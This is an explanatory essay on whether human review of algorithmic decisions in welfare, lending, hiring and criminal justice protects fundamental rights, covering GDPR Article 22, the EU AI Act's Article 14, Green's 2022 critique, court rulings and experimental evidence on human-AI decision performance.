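# Does human oversight of automated decisions protect fundamental rights? The empirical evidence

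## What is a human in the loop supposed to protect?

A human in the loop is a person who must approve, or can change, an individual decision that an algorithm has made or recommended. Public agencies and companies use algorithms to help decide who receives a welfare benefit, a loan, a job interview or release before trial, and many laws permit this only if a person reviews the result. Lawmakers expect the reviewer to catch mistakes, prevent discrimination and keep some human judgment in decisions that can seriously affect people's lives. Whether reviewers actually do these things is an empirical question.

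Suppose a woman claims housing benefit. The agency's software finds a mismatch between the income she declared and payroll records, gives her claim a high risk score and recommends stopping payment. A risk score is a number or category that predicts how likely a person is to do or suffer something, and it is shown to an official who decides. Here the official is a caseworker, who notices in the file that the employer entered two months' wages in one month and lets the payment continue. The caseworker is the overseer, the person who reviews the algorithm's output (in other settings a judge, a recruiter or a police officer). Her decision is an override, a final decision that departs from that output. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, gives a similar example. It argues that an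 automated eligibility system should alert a human operator when income records conflict with what the claimant declared, or when there is hardship that no document shows.

The agency could have handled the claim in three ways. It could have applied the output without review (the algorithm alone), had a caseworker decide without the score (the human alone), or shown the caseworker the score and let her decide (the overseen decision). To learn whether oversight protects anyone, we have to compare the overseen decision with both alternatives. Comparing it with the algorithm alone shows what the caseworker adds, and comparing it with the human alone shows how the score affects her judgment, for better or worse.

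Human oversight, in this sense, is judgment applied to a particular output. Green (2022) draws the same boundary in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, a survey of 41 such policies. A judge deciding whether to follow a recommendation to release a defendant is exercising human oversight, but a public task force debating whether courts should use the tool at all is not. Green prefers what he calls institutional oversight, which requires an agency to justify an algorithm with evidence and obtain public approval before using it.

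### The values at stake

Lawmakers and scholars expect human reviewers to protect at least six values. Even in a single benefit claim, a reviewer can fail to protect each of them in a different way.

| Value | What failure would look like |
|---|---|
| Correct decisions and due process | The agency stops a payment that the claimant was entitled to, with no notice and no hearing. |
| Non-discrimination | The software wrongly flags claimants from one ethnic group more often than others, and caseworkers confirm the flags. |
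| Attention to individual circumstances | The caseworker sees the income mismatch and misses the illness that explains it. |
| Dignity | A score settles the case, and nobody at the agency deals with the claimant as a person. |
| Ability to contest | The claimant objects, and a second official reads the same score back to her. |
| Accountability | The agency blames the software vendor, the vendor blames the caseworker, and nobody answers for the error. |

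*Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025), a study of fairness in the EU's AI legislation, groups the arguments for human oversight into three kinds. A person can counteract bias and error, bring empathy, and bear legal responsibility, which an AI system cannot do because it has no legal personality. In the paper's example of empathy, a teacher learns that a failing student has an undiagnosed condition or looks after siblings at home, and changes the form of assessment instead of recording another fail. Green adds due process, because people subject to automated decisions often receive no notice and have no real means of inspecting or challenging them.

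Protecting these values requires different things of the overseer. Correctness and non-discrimination concern results, so a researcher can in principle count wrong decisions and compare groups, though fairness is hard to measure. A difference between groups in decisions or errors is a disparity, but not necessarily unlawful discrimination. Dignity depends at least partly on how the agency treats the claimant. A caseworker who listens to her may have respected her even if he then stops the payment, but arguably has not if he approves a correct output without opening the file.

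These values can also conflict. Green draws on the political scientist Michael Lipsky, who described an "essential paradox" in the work of front-line officials, who must follow rules to treat everyone equally but also use discretion to respond to individual cases. A caseworker who can excuse a late form because the claimant was in hospital can also excuse late forms more readily for claimants who resemble her. Policymakers hope that combining a person with an algorithm will give both consistency and flexibility, but it could just as well combine the algorithm's rigidity with the person's prejudices.

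### What the laws require

The oldest of the main provisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, which has applied since 2018. The text, reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person may have a right to human intervention, according to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*. Recital 71 of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, reprinted by the German consultancy DATUREX,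 mentions three further safeguards: the chance to express one's point of view, an explanation of the decision, and a way to challenge it.

A human can be involved at two points. The first is before the decision takes effect. If that involvement is real, the decision is no longer solely automated and Article 22 does not restrict it, which gives institutions an obvious reason to involve a person whether or not that person improves anything. The second is afterwards, when someone subject to a solely automated decision allowed under one of the exceptions asks for a person to review it. A decision is solely automated if it has no human involvement, or only token involvement.

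The GDPR is under revision. Member states agreed on a negotiating position in October 2026, but talks with the European Parliament cannot start until Parliament agrees on its own, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Article 22 therefore remains unchanged for now.

The EU's AI Act takes another approach. It makes oversight a design requirement for systems that it classes as high-risk, among them many used in welfare, hiring, policing and credit. Under Article 14, which the European Commission's *Article 14* sets out in its current version, such systems must be built so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, must either build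 oversight measures into the product or identify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The people assigned to oversight must be in a position to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
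- intervene in its operation or stop it.

For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

Automation bias, a psychological term that rarely appears in statutes, is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough independent checking. Article 14 of the AI Act places the duty to enable awareness of this bias mainly on providers. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that this focus does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. Their objection seems right for the benefit office, because a software company can put a warning on the screen but does not set the number of files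 a caseworker must close each week. Article 14 also does not specify how many errors an overseer should catch.

None of this is binding yet. The high-risk duties were due to start applying in August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them by adopting an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the published law, cites late technical standards and unfinished national arrangements as reasons for changing the Act. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms these dates. Systems already in service before then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public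 authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A benefit agency that installs its software in 2027 and doesn't significantly change the design could therefore run it for almost three years before Article 14 applies.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which covers federal departments, requires more human involvement when a system's likely impact is greater. Officials must assess that impact before using the system and assign it to one of four levels. The system may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels. At the two higher levels, as Green describes the 2021 version, people must intervene during the process and make the final decision. A newer American example, California's SB 947, is a 2026 law on automated firing decisions.

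### When does a person count?

When a rule depends on human involvement, organisations have a reason to involve people as little as possible, and European courts have had to decide how much involvement is enough. The leading judgment concerns SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. She asked SCHUFA to explain how it had calculated the score, but the company cited trade secrecy and gave her only a general outline. It also argued that it had only supplied the score and that the lender had made the decision.

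The EU Court of Justice rejected that argument on 7 December 2023. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 when a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract. The judges relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. They also reasoned that the alternative reading would leave a gap in protection, because the lender would not have the information the applicant needed and SCHUFA, which had it, would have no duty to her under the article. Having a person make the final decision is therefore no defence if the score has in practice already determined it. The court did not specify how strongly the third party must draw on the score. Corrêa and colleagues read this judgment, with an earlier one on airline passenger data, as establishing a link in EU law between fairness and human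 intervention.

Eight months before SCHUFA, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the role of human reviewers at Uber, which had deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. A lower court had accepted Uber's claim that a specialist team had examined the cases. The appeal judges were not persuaded that the human involvement was much more than symbolic, because Uber had not heard the drivers before dismissing them or shown what qualifications or knowledge its reviewers had. In a parallel case, the same court ordered Ola, a rival ride-hailing firm, to explain how it used fraud probability scores and earnings profiles in automated decisions about drivers.

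Together, the rulings let a claimant challenge a decision by showing either that the automated output nearly always determines the result, or that the reviewer lacked the knowledge, information or contact with her that a real decision would need. But an institution that defeats both arguments has proved only that a person took part. Uber could have trained its fraud team, given each driver a hearing and still dismissed the wrong people. The EDPS calls oversight "effective" only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, and neither court asked for evidence of such an impact.

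### Four ways for review to go wrong

Automation bias can affect an overseer who is trying to do the job properly. The caseworker reads the whole file, but the score has already influenced what she looks for, and the payroll mismatch looks like fraud to her because the software flagged it as fraud. Rubber-stamping means approving outputs without examining the case. She may do this even if she doesn't trust the software, because she has no time or because she fears the consequences of departing from a recommendation that later proves correct. The EDPS considers that fear a real limit on an overseer's authority. When people defer in either way, the decision is formally theirs but in substance automated, which the EDPS calls "quasi-automation", a term it borrows from the researcher Ben Wagner.

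Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject algorithmic advice even when following it would give better results. An averse caseworker often overrides the system, which can look like vigilance in the agency's statistics, but some of her overrides replace a correct output with a mistake.

Selective adherence means following algorithmic advice more often when it agrees with one's own beliefs or stereotypes. Suppose the caseworker confirms nearly every fraud flag against migrants but looks for innocent explanations when anyone else is flagged. Her overall override rate might be ordinary, but migrants would make up a larger share of the people who lose benefits than of the people the software flagged. Her decisions would cause discrimination that the law relies on her to prevent.

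## What did Green's 2022 critique claim, and does its argument hold?

In his 2022 survey, Green argues that a law relying on human reviewers may do harm as well as fail to help. He claims that reviewers generally cannot catch the errors and biases lawmakers expect them to, and that requiring their involvement makes flawed algorithms look safer than they are. Later writers on oversight often start from his article, including some who think better institutions could make oversight work.

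### The 41 policies

Green's sample consisted of 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of guidance from governments and the bodies they appoint, and ten documents about two controversial kinds of American risk assessment. Criminal courts use one kind to predict, for example, whether police will arrest a defendant again. The other, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, helps child-welfare staff in a Pennsylvania county decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. To find the documents, Green searched for recent legislation on AI and privacy, followed up academic and press coverage, and looked for what the tools' vendors and managers had published. He kept those that gave official instruction or guidance on how people should oversee public-sector algorithms.

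He then read each document for its main principle of oversight, letting the categories emerge from the texts instead of fixing them beforehand.

| Approach | Documents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | Article 22 of the GDPR |
| Stress human discretion | 14 | The guide to COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use, encourages staff to override it where appropriate |
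| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition |

Twelve of the laws on solely automated decisions also give people an explicit right to human intervention afterwards. None of the seven documents that call for "meaningful" input defines the word precisely. Together they suggest that the reviewer must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh everything relevant to the case.

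The counts cover only the documents Green collected, not all the world's laws. Eleven of the 20 documents on solely automated decisions are the GDPR, the EU's parallel directive on law enforcement, and national laws implementing EU data-protection rules, so they are closer to one political choice than to eleven separate ones. Ten of the 14 documents on discretion concern the American tools, which Green included because they were controversial.

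Green also observes, in a point that depends less on the counts, that policymakers invoke human rights and dignity as reasons for human oversight but rarely cite evidence that oversight advances either. The European Commission, for example, called human oversight "strictly necessary" for reducing risks to fundamental rights when it proposed the AI Act. When policymakers do cite research on how people use algorithms, they usually do so to warn that people rely on algorithms too much. Green finds this lack of cited evidence striking because governments often defend the algorithms themselves as "evidence-based".

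### The argument in three steps

1. People cannot reliably perform the oversight that policies ask of them.
2. Policies that assume they can make flawed algorithms seem acceptable, and shift the blame for harm from agency leaders and vendors to front-line staff.
3. Governments should therefore stop treating human oversight as the main safeguard. An agency should have to justify an algorithm, and any human review of it, before using it.

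Green presents the second step as a consequence of the first, but part of it does not depend on the first. He argues that even ideal overseers, who followed every correct output and overrode every wrong one, would make it harder to object to systems that are unjust no matter how accurate they are, and his main example is police facial recognition. Someone who thinks police facial recognition is acceptable if it is accurate enough will disagree. No experiment on reviewers can settle that dispute, but Green's remaining claims are empirical.

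### Can people do what the policies ask?

Green's first premise is that people "cannot reliably perform any of the desired oversight functions", which he concludes from most of the studies he reviewed. He cites studies in which people trusted wrong outputs and discounted correct ones, and research on live facial recognition in London in which police officers judged the system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. He adds that judges already have the authority to override risk scores and often use it in ways that make outcomes worse. In simulated cases, seeing a risk score also led judges, law students and laypeople to give risk more weight relative to other considerations, which is a problem for any policy that requires them to weigh all relevant considerations.

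Much of this research measures accuracy. Goodwin and Fildes, for instance, tested in 1999 whether a statistical forecast improved people's predictions of time series. Accuracy matters to a benefit claimant, because a wrong prediction of fraud can make her lose the payment. But a forecasting study cannot show whether an official heard her side, whether she could contest the decision, or who was held responsible for the mistake. Some of Green's evidence directly concerns discrimination, including experiments in which people showed racial bias in how they used algorithmic advice.

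Some of the participants were also members of the public, who had no caseload, case files or career to protect. Green defends such experiments as a quick and inexpensive first stage that gives some insight into how experts behave, and he wants researchers to test practitioners next.

Green reports that algorithmic advice can make people's predictions more accurate, but that people typically misjudge when to depart from it. Overseen decisions can therefore be more accurate than a human's alone but less accurate than the algorithm's alone. A lawmaker who cared only about accuracy might want to remove the reviewer. Green rejects that conclusion because he also cares about discretion and due process. If those values matter, however, studies of accuracy are not enough to condemn oversight either.

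Green acknowledges a contrary finding from Allegheny County, where staff overrode many of the screening tool's errors. This one success does not overturn a large body of research, but it does show that people can sometimes correct an algorithm's mistakes.

Green also moves between a weaker claim, that oversight policies lack empirical support, and a stronger one, that human discretion does not improve outcomes. A gap in the research is enough to support the weaker claim, but the stronger one requires studies that looked for an improvement and did not find it. Such studies exist for catching wrong predictions. On dignity, Green cites research showing that people find algorithmic evaluation dehumanising, but he cites no test of whether adding a human reviewer changes that or makes decisions easier to contest. For dignity and contestability, his evidence therefore supports only the weaker claim.

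The weaker claim is enough to support much of Green's conclusion. He would presume oversight ineffective until an agency shows otherwise, so missing evidence counts against the agency, much as it counts against a company that wants to sell a new drug. But missing evidence does not show that the reviewers in any particular office are failing. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz and colleagues wrote that researchers still had not adequately addressed the question of when oversight is effective.

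Green also has a theoretical reason to expect oversight to fail. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation", one of which is that organisations automate a task because a machine does it better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check the machine. Judging a prediction can then be harder than making one. This argument is persuasive when the person and the algorithm have the same information, but less so in the housing-benefit example. The caseworker had spotted a payroll error that the software had not taken into account, so she didn't need to be better than the software at predicting fraud.

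### Do the policies make bad systems acceptable?

Green's main legal example is *State v. Loomis*, decided by the Wisconsin Supreme Court in 2016. Eric Loomis argued that the use of a COMPAS score in his sentencing violated due process. The court acknowledged that the tool was imperfect but allowed sentencing judges to keep using it, provided they exercised discretion and saw a list of concerns about it. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because, in its view, he would have received the same one without the score.

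Green sees a contradiction in this reasoning. Risk scores can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so courts have no reason to use them if they may not change any. He thinks the court should have asked whether COMPAS was good enough to show to a judge at all. The Indiana Supreme Court had similarly relied on judicial discretion in 2010.

In both rulings, judges gave human discretion as a reason to permit an algorithm. The rulings do not show that the judges would have banned it otherwise, or that courts adopted more risk scores afterwards. To show that an oversight rule increases the use of bad systems, a researcher would have to compare agencies under the rule with similar agencies outside it, count the systems each adopted, and check how well those systems worked. Green makes no such comparison. He relies on court reasoning and on how agencies defend their tools. Austria's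 public employment service, for example, praised its algorithm for assessing job seekers as objective and precise, but called it a mere "second opinion" when critics objected.

Part of the mechanism has experimental support. Aoki found in 2021 that hearing about a human in the loop raised people's initial trust in an AI system. Public trust could well make a bad system easier to introduce, but the experiment didn't measure what agencies then did.

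Green's own account of the GDPR-style laws suggests that they may have had little effect on adoption in some of the most controversial areas. He points out that a person usually already made the final decision in criminal justice and child welfare, so restrictions on solely automated decisions changed little there. The laws might still have given agencies a useful argument for adoption, but that is a weaker criticism than saying they caused it.

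The loophole he describes is easier to document. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission an annual independent audit for race and gender bias, publish it, and notify applicants. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those reached by people. Two employers could therefore use the same software but have different duties because one says its recruiters give the score less weight.

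For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues asked 155 students to search the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, as a job seeker might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 26 employers that replied to a follow-up, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers could not tell whether employers that had not posted an audit were breaking the law. An employer might use no such tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or might have an audit that it prefers not to publish. They call this uncertainty "null compliance". The law's definition allows employers to try to escape it by pointing to human judgment, but because of this uncertainty we don't know how many did.

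### Who takes the blame?

Accountability requires that the people who answer for a harm had the power to prevent it. Green argues that human oversight undermines this, and his example is the first known wrongful arrest in the United States caused by faulty facial recognition. Detroit police arrested a Black man based on a match that, by Green's account, was clearly incorrect. The three companies behind the system immediately blamed the people operating it. The police chief later said on television that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed" and blamed a sloppy investigation. The department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

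The detective could have investigated properly, and Green does not argue that front-line staff should be immune from blame. But he did not decide that the American city with the largest share of Black residents should use a system known to perform poorly on Black faces. Disciplining him addressed one cause of the arrest but not that decision.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls people in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver, a human operator with little real control can take the blame for a system's failure and protect the system and the organisation behind it. In 2018 a self-driving car warned its operator 0.2 seconds before hitting and killing a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, according to The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*. An operator warned that late can be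 blamed for the crash but could hardly have prevented it.

These cases show that blame can fall on the nearest person, but they don't show that oversight laws cause this. Green himself calls the pattern long-standing, and it appeared in industrial accidents well before there were laws about algorithms. A law could still make the problem worse by giving an institution a designated person to blame. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) raises this concern about UK and EU law. It argues that oversight often fails for reasons outside the reviewer's control, and that the law should account for this when assigning responsibility, to avoid "scapegoating". Researchers could test whether oversight laws worsen the problem by comparing how institutions with and without a required reviewer respond to known errors, including whom they punish and whether they change the system.

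### What critics and allies reply

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, agree with much of Green's diagnosis. They describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after engineers' lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they add a person to make up for an algorithm's weakness. The law then rarely accounts for how the person and the machine will work together. They propose regulating the whole "human-in-the-loop system", starting by choosing which of many possible roles the person should play.

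This weakens Green's first premise. A caseworker who never improves on the software's accuracy might still explain a decision to the claimant or answer questions about it, and evidence that people forecast poorly has little bearing on either task. But an agency whose reviewers fail to catch errors may simply claim that catching errors was never their purpose. The reply works only if the agency states the reviewer's role in advance and can show that reviewers perform it.

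Johann Laux, who co-wrote *Automation bias in the AI Act*, accepts that overseers may lack competence or have bad incentives, and proposes to design institutions accordingly. He calls this "institutionalised distrust", borrowing from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that democracies earn trust partly by building in safeguards such as fixed terms of office, divided powers and independent courts. Laux distinguishes reviewers who can influence a decision as it is being made from auditors and appeal bodies who can only correct it later. His proposals for them include:

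- written justifications, backed by tests of how well overseers perform;
- regular rotation of auditors;
- decisions by groups instead of individuals;
- a right of appeal, with liability where overseers fail.

Some of these proposals conflict. Rotating auditors makes it harder for a company to win them over, but each new auditor has to learn the work. People working in groups can correct or amplify one another's errors. Laux also points out a difficulty in Green's demand for evidence. Deaths and injuries are a fairly clear measure of safety, but people disagree about what makes a decision fair. An agency's written justification could make that disagreement look settled. Laux's framework rests on democratic theory, so it is more useful for suggesting what might be worth trying than for showing what works.

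Green concedes that better design is likely to improve oversight somewhat, for example if reviewers make a preliminary judgment before seeing the algorithm's suggestion, and he calls the extent of the possible improvement an open empirical question. He doubts that training or design could remove the problem completely, partly because policymakers want both consistent rules and flexible discretion without saying how to balance them. That doubt is reasonable, but the studies he cites cannot confirm it because it is a forecast about future designs.

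### Does institutional oversight have better evidence behind it?

Green's alternative has two steps. In the first, an agency writes a report justifying the algorithm. He would ban some uses outright, including police facial recognition. For the rest, the agency considers how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is, judged by rigorous tests of its accuracy and fairness and by how open its code and data are to inspection. If the decision requires a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide without it. If the decision requires little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the agency can rely mostly on the algorithm. In mixed cases, people should decide alone unless tests show that the algorithm improves their decisions.

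Any plan to combine human judgment with an algorithm would need its own evidence. Developers would first run laboratory experiments on laypeople, then test practitioners. If the results justified using the algorithm, the agency would monitor staff overrides for problems such as racial disparities.

In the second step, the agency publishes the report and may not use the algorithm until the public or a democratically accountable body approves it. Green's model for local governments is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a 2018 ordinance requires city departments to get the City Council's approval before using surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the procedure they already follow for writing regulations, in which they publish a proposal, invite comments and respond to them.

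He offers these procedures as models, without citing evidence that they have protected anyone's rights. New York's experience with Local Law 144 gives some reason for caution, although the law is weaker than his proposal because it does not require public approval before a tool is used. Audits under the law compare how often a tool selects or favours each group, and a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination in American employment law. Wright and colleagues found only nine ratios below 0.8 among the 386 in the audits that employers published. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The public may therefore be seeing mainly the favourable results.

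Enforcement has been poor too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The responsible department had trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose that they used AI, according to the comptroller's notice, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted.

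The city has a similar problem with its own software. A state audit found that the city relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use (City & State, August 2026). A city spokesperson replied that the city's latest annual report had documented a record number of tools. Green's approval process could have the same weakness, because an agency that does not think of its software as an algorithm will not ask for permission to use it.

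One anecdote weakly suggests that demanding more of users in advance can change what they do. An employer told Wright and colleagues that it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but chose not to use them for New York jobs to comply with the law. This does not show whether applicants were treated any better as a result.

Institutional oversight is also unproven by the standard that Green sets for human oversight. His proposal would still have a practical advantage, because agencies would have to test their reviewers before relying on them. Those tests would produce evidence about human oversight even if the public approval process did little to protect rights.

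## What would a study have to measure?

Before an agency can test its reviewers, as Green proposes, it has to decide what would count as success. Suppose it chooses one value, such as correct decisions, and a way to measure it, such as the number of eligible claimants who lose their benefit. It can then put a number on each of the two comparisons described earlier:

- effect of oversight = value achieved by overseen decisions − value achieved by the algorithm alone
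- effect of the algorithm = value achieved by overseen decisions − value achieved by the human alone

The laws assume that oversight has a positive effect, whereas a manager deciding whether to buy the software wants to know the effect of the algorithm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as effective if it makes harm from the system less likely and less severe. Testing for this requires comparing the algorithm under oversight with the algorithm alone.

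The two effects can have opposite signs. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people did several tasks, either alone or with advice from an AI system that was right 73% of the time. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the advice. The algorithm therefore improved people's accuracy by 14 percentage points, but oversight reduced accuracy by four points compared with the system alone. When the task was to identify birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the advice, so the algorithm added nine points and oversight added 17.

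Many studies report only the effect of adding the algorithm. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a later review of experiments with generative AI, collected 1,955 comparisons between people working with AI and people working alone, but only 171 came with a result for the AI alone. Leaving that result out can be reasonable, since a hospital or court that is not allowed to automate a decision has little use for it. But people then cite such studies as evidence that human review makes algorithms safer, which a study cannot show without testing the algorithm alone. The hotel-review experiment would have looked like a success if it had left out that test.

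### Does adding a person improve performance?

The 2024 review is more useful here because it included only experiments that reported all three arrangements. The researchers registered their plan in advance and searched for studies published between January 2020 and June 2023. They found 106 experiments in 74 papers, which gave them 370 results to combine. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

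| People and AI together, compared with | Average effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone (effect of the algorithm) | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Algorithm alone (effect of oversight) | 0.30 | −0.03 to 0.62 |
| Whichever of the two did better alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |

The review's headline finding of −0.23 means that an organisation would on average have done better to pick the stronger performer, human or algorithm, and let it work alone. It does not show that human oversight makes algorithms worse, because in 121 of the 370 results the stronger performer was the human. The average effect of oversight was positive, but too uncertain to rule out no effect.

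That average also combines two opposite results. Where the AI was better than people, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. Where people were better, the combination outperformed both, by 0.46 over the people alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. If so, Bainbridge's irony holds, and review adds least where the software outperforms the staff. An agency that has never tested its staff against the software doesn't know which performs better.

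The results varied greatly between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular office. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the loss against the better performer disappeared in the studies from 2022 and 2023. The 2024 review also found signs that researchers were more likely to publish experiments in which AI helped people, so its estimate of 0.64 may be too high.

The 2026 analysis found much the same pattern in newer experiments. People with generative AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better performer by 0.35, a figure based on only 54 experiments. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The researchers also excluded simple predictive models, including many of the risk scores that courts and welfare agencies use.

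Both analyses, like much of the research Green cites, measure performance, such as accuracy and speed, but not the protection of rights. Even in a study of real benefit claims, average accuracy could rise while most of the remaining errors affected one group.

### What an override rate can hide

Suppose an agency uses software to decide 1,000 benefit claims, 500 from group A and 500 from group B. The software wrongly refuses 20 people in group A and 60 in group B, and decides the rest correctly. Maria, a caseworker, reviews the decisions and overrides 25, all of them wrongful refusals, 10 in group A and 15 in group B.

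| | Algorithm alone | With Maria reviewing |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals in group A | 20 (4%) | 10 (2%) |
| Wrongful refusals in group B | 60 (12%) | 45 (9%) |
| Total errors | 80 | 55 |
| Gap between the error rates | 8 percentage points | 7 percentage points |
| Group B's error rate divided by group A's | 3 | 4.5 |

Maria has prevented 25 errors, and most of the people she helped belong to group B. The gap between the two groups' error rates has narrowed by a percentage point. But she corrected half of group A's errors and only a quarter of group B's, so a member of group B is now four and a half times as likely as a member of group A to lose a benefit wrongly, up from three times. A study could correctly report that she reduced inequality, using the gap, or that she increased it, using the ratio. If all 25 errors she corrected had been in group B, total errors would still have fallen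 to 55, but the gap would have shrunk to three points and the ratio to 1.75.

Her colleague Tom reviews the same 1,000 decisions and also overrides 25. Every decision he changes was already correct, so errors rise from 80 to 105. Maria and Tom have the same override rate, 2.5%, but she removes 25 errors and he adds 25. To detect this difference, the agency needs to know which of the original decisions were wrong.

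### Why rare errors are hard to catch

Maria and Tom differ in how well they can tell a wrong output from a correct one. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose studying this with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse how people pick out a signal, such as a faint sound, from background noise. In oversight, the signal is an error by the algorithm. An overseer can catch an error (a hit) or overlook it (a miss), and can accept a correct output or reject it (a false alarm).

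An override rate reflects both an overseer's sensitivity and her response bias, which signal detection theory separates. Sensitivity is how well she can distinguish errors from correct outputs. Response bias is her threshold for reporting an error given the evidence she sees. A caseworker with a low threshold overrides on a slight suspicion, so she catches more errors but also rejects more correct outputs. To catch more errors without rejecting more correct outputs, she needs better sensitivity.

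Article 14 requires overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but a warning on the screen might make a caseworker more suspicious without making her any better at finding errors. Laux and Ruschemeier warn in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that measures against automation bias can lead overseers to overcorrect, which can itself violate the rights of the people whose cases they decide.

Even a capable overseer can do harm when errors are rare. Suppose an overseer catches 75% of wrong outputs and rejects only 10% of correct ones. If the software makes 80 errors in 1,000 decisions, she catches 60 of them but also rejects 92 of the 920 correct outputs, so total errors rise from 80 to 112. If the software made 400 errors in 1,000 decisions, the same overseer would reduce the total to 160.

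In general, if *p* is the share of outputs that are wrong, review reduces the number of errors only when

hit rate ÷ false-alarm rate > (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

At an error rate of 8%, overrides correct more errors than they introduce only if the overseer is more than 11.5 times as likely to reject a wrong output as a correct one. Leila is 7.5 times as likely. She could override only when the evidence is very strong, but she would then miss more wrongful refusals. A low override rate can therefore come from careful review of fairly accurate software as well as from rubber-stamping.

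The formula treats all errors as equally bad, but a benefit agency might not want to. If Leila's 60 corrections reverse wrongful refusals, her 92 false alarms pay people who were not entitled, and wrongly refusing someone is twice as bad as wrongly paying someone, her corrections outweigh her mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues make a similar point about medical diagnosis and bail, where a person who lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if she prevents a few disastrous errors. Someone has to make a value judgment about how much worse one error is than another.

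The rarity of errors also affects attention. Gaube and colleagues note that people struggle to stay vigilant during long periods of passive monitoring. If 1% of outputs are wrong, a participant who reviews 50 cases may never see an error, so researchers plant more errors than a real overseer would meet. This may make participants more alert, and the experiment may therefore overstate how many errors a caseworker would catch in her third year on the job.

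### When nobody learns the right answer

In bail and lending, often nobody knows which decisions were wrong, though the examples so far depend on knowing this. We never find out whether a detained defendant would have committed a crime while free, or whether an applicant who was refused a loan would have repaid it. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) uses both cases to explain the selective labels problem, in which earlier human decisions determine whose outcomes researchers can see.

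Assuming that detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records can bias a study against the judge who oversees the algorithm. The judge may have detained a man because of a threat he made in the courtroom, which is in neither the data nor the algorithm's calculation. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) identifies this extra information as a further difficulty in comparing algorithms with human decision-makers. If the judge was right about the threat, the man was more dangerous than the study assumes. This makes an algorithm that would have released him look better than it should, and makes the judge look needlessly harsh.

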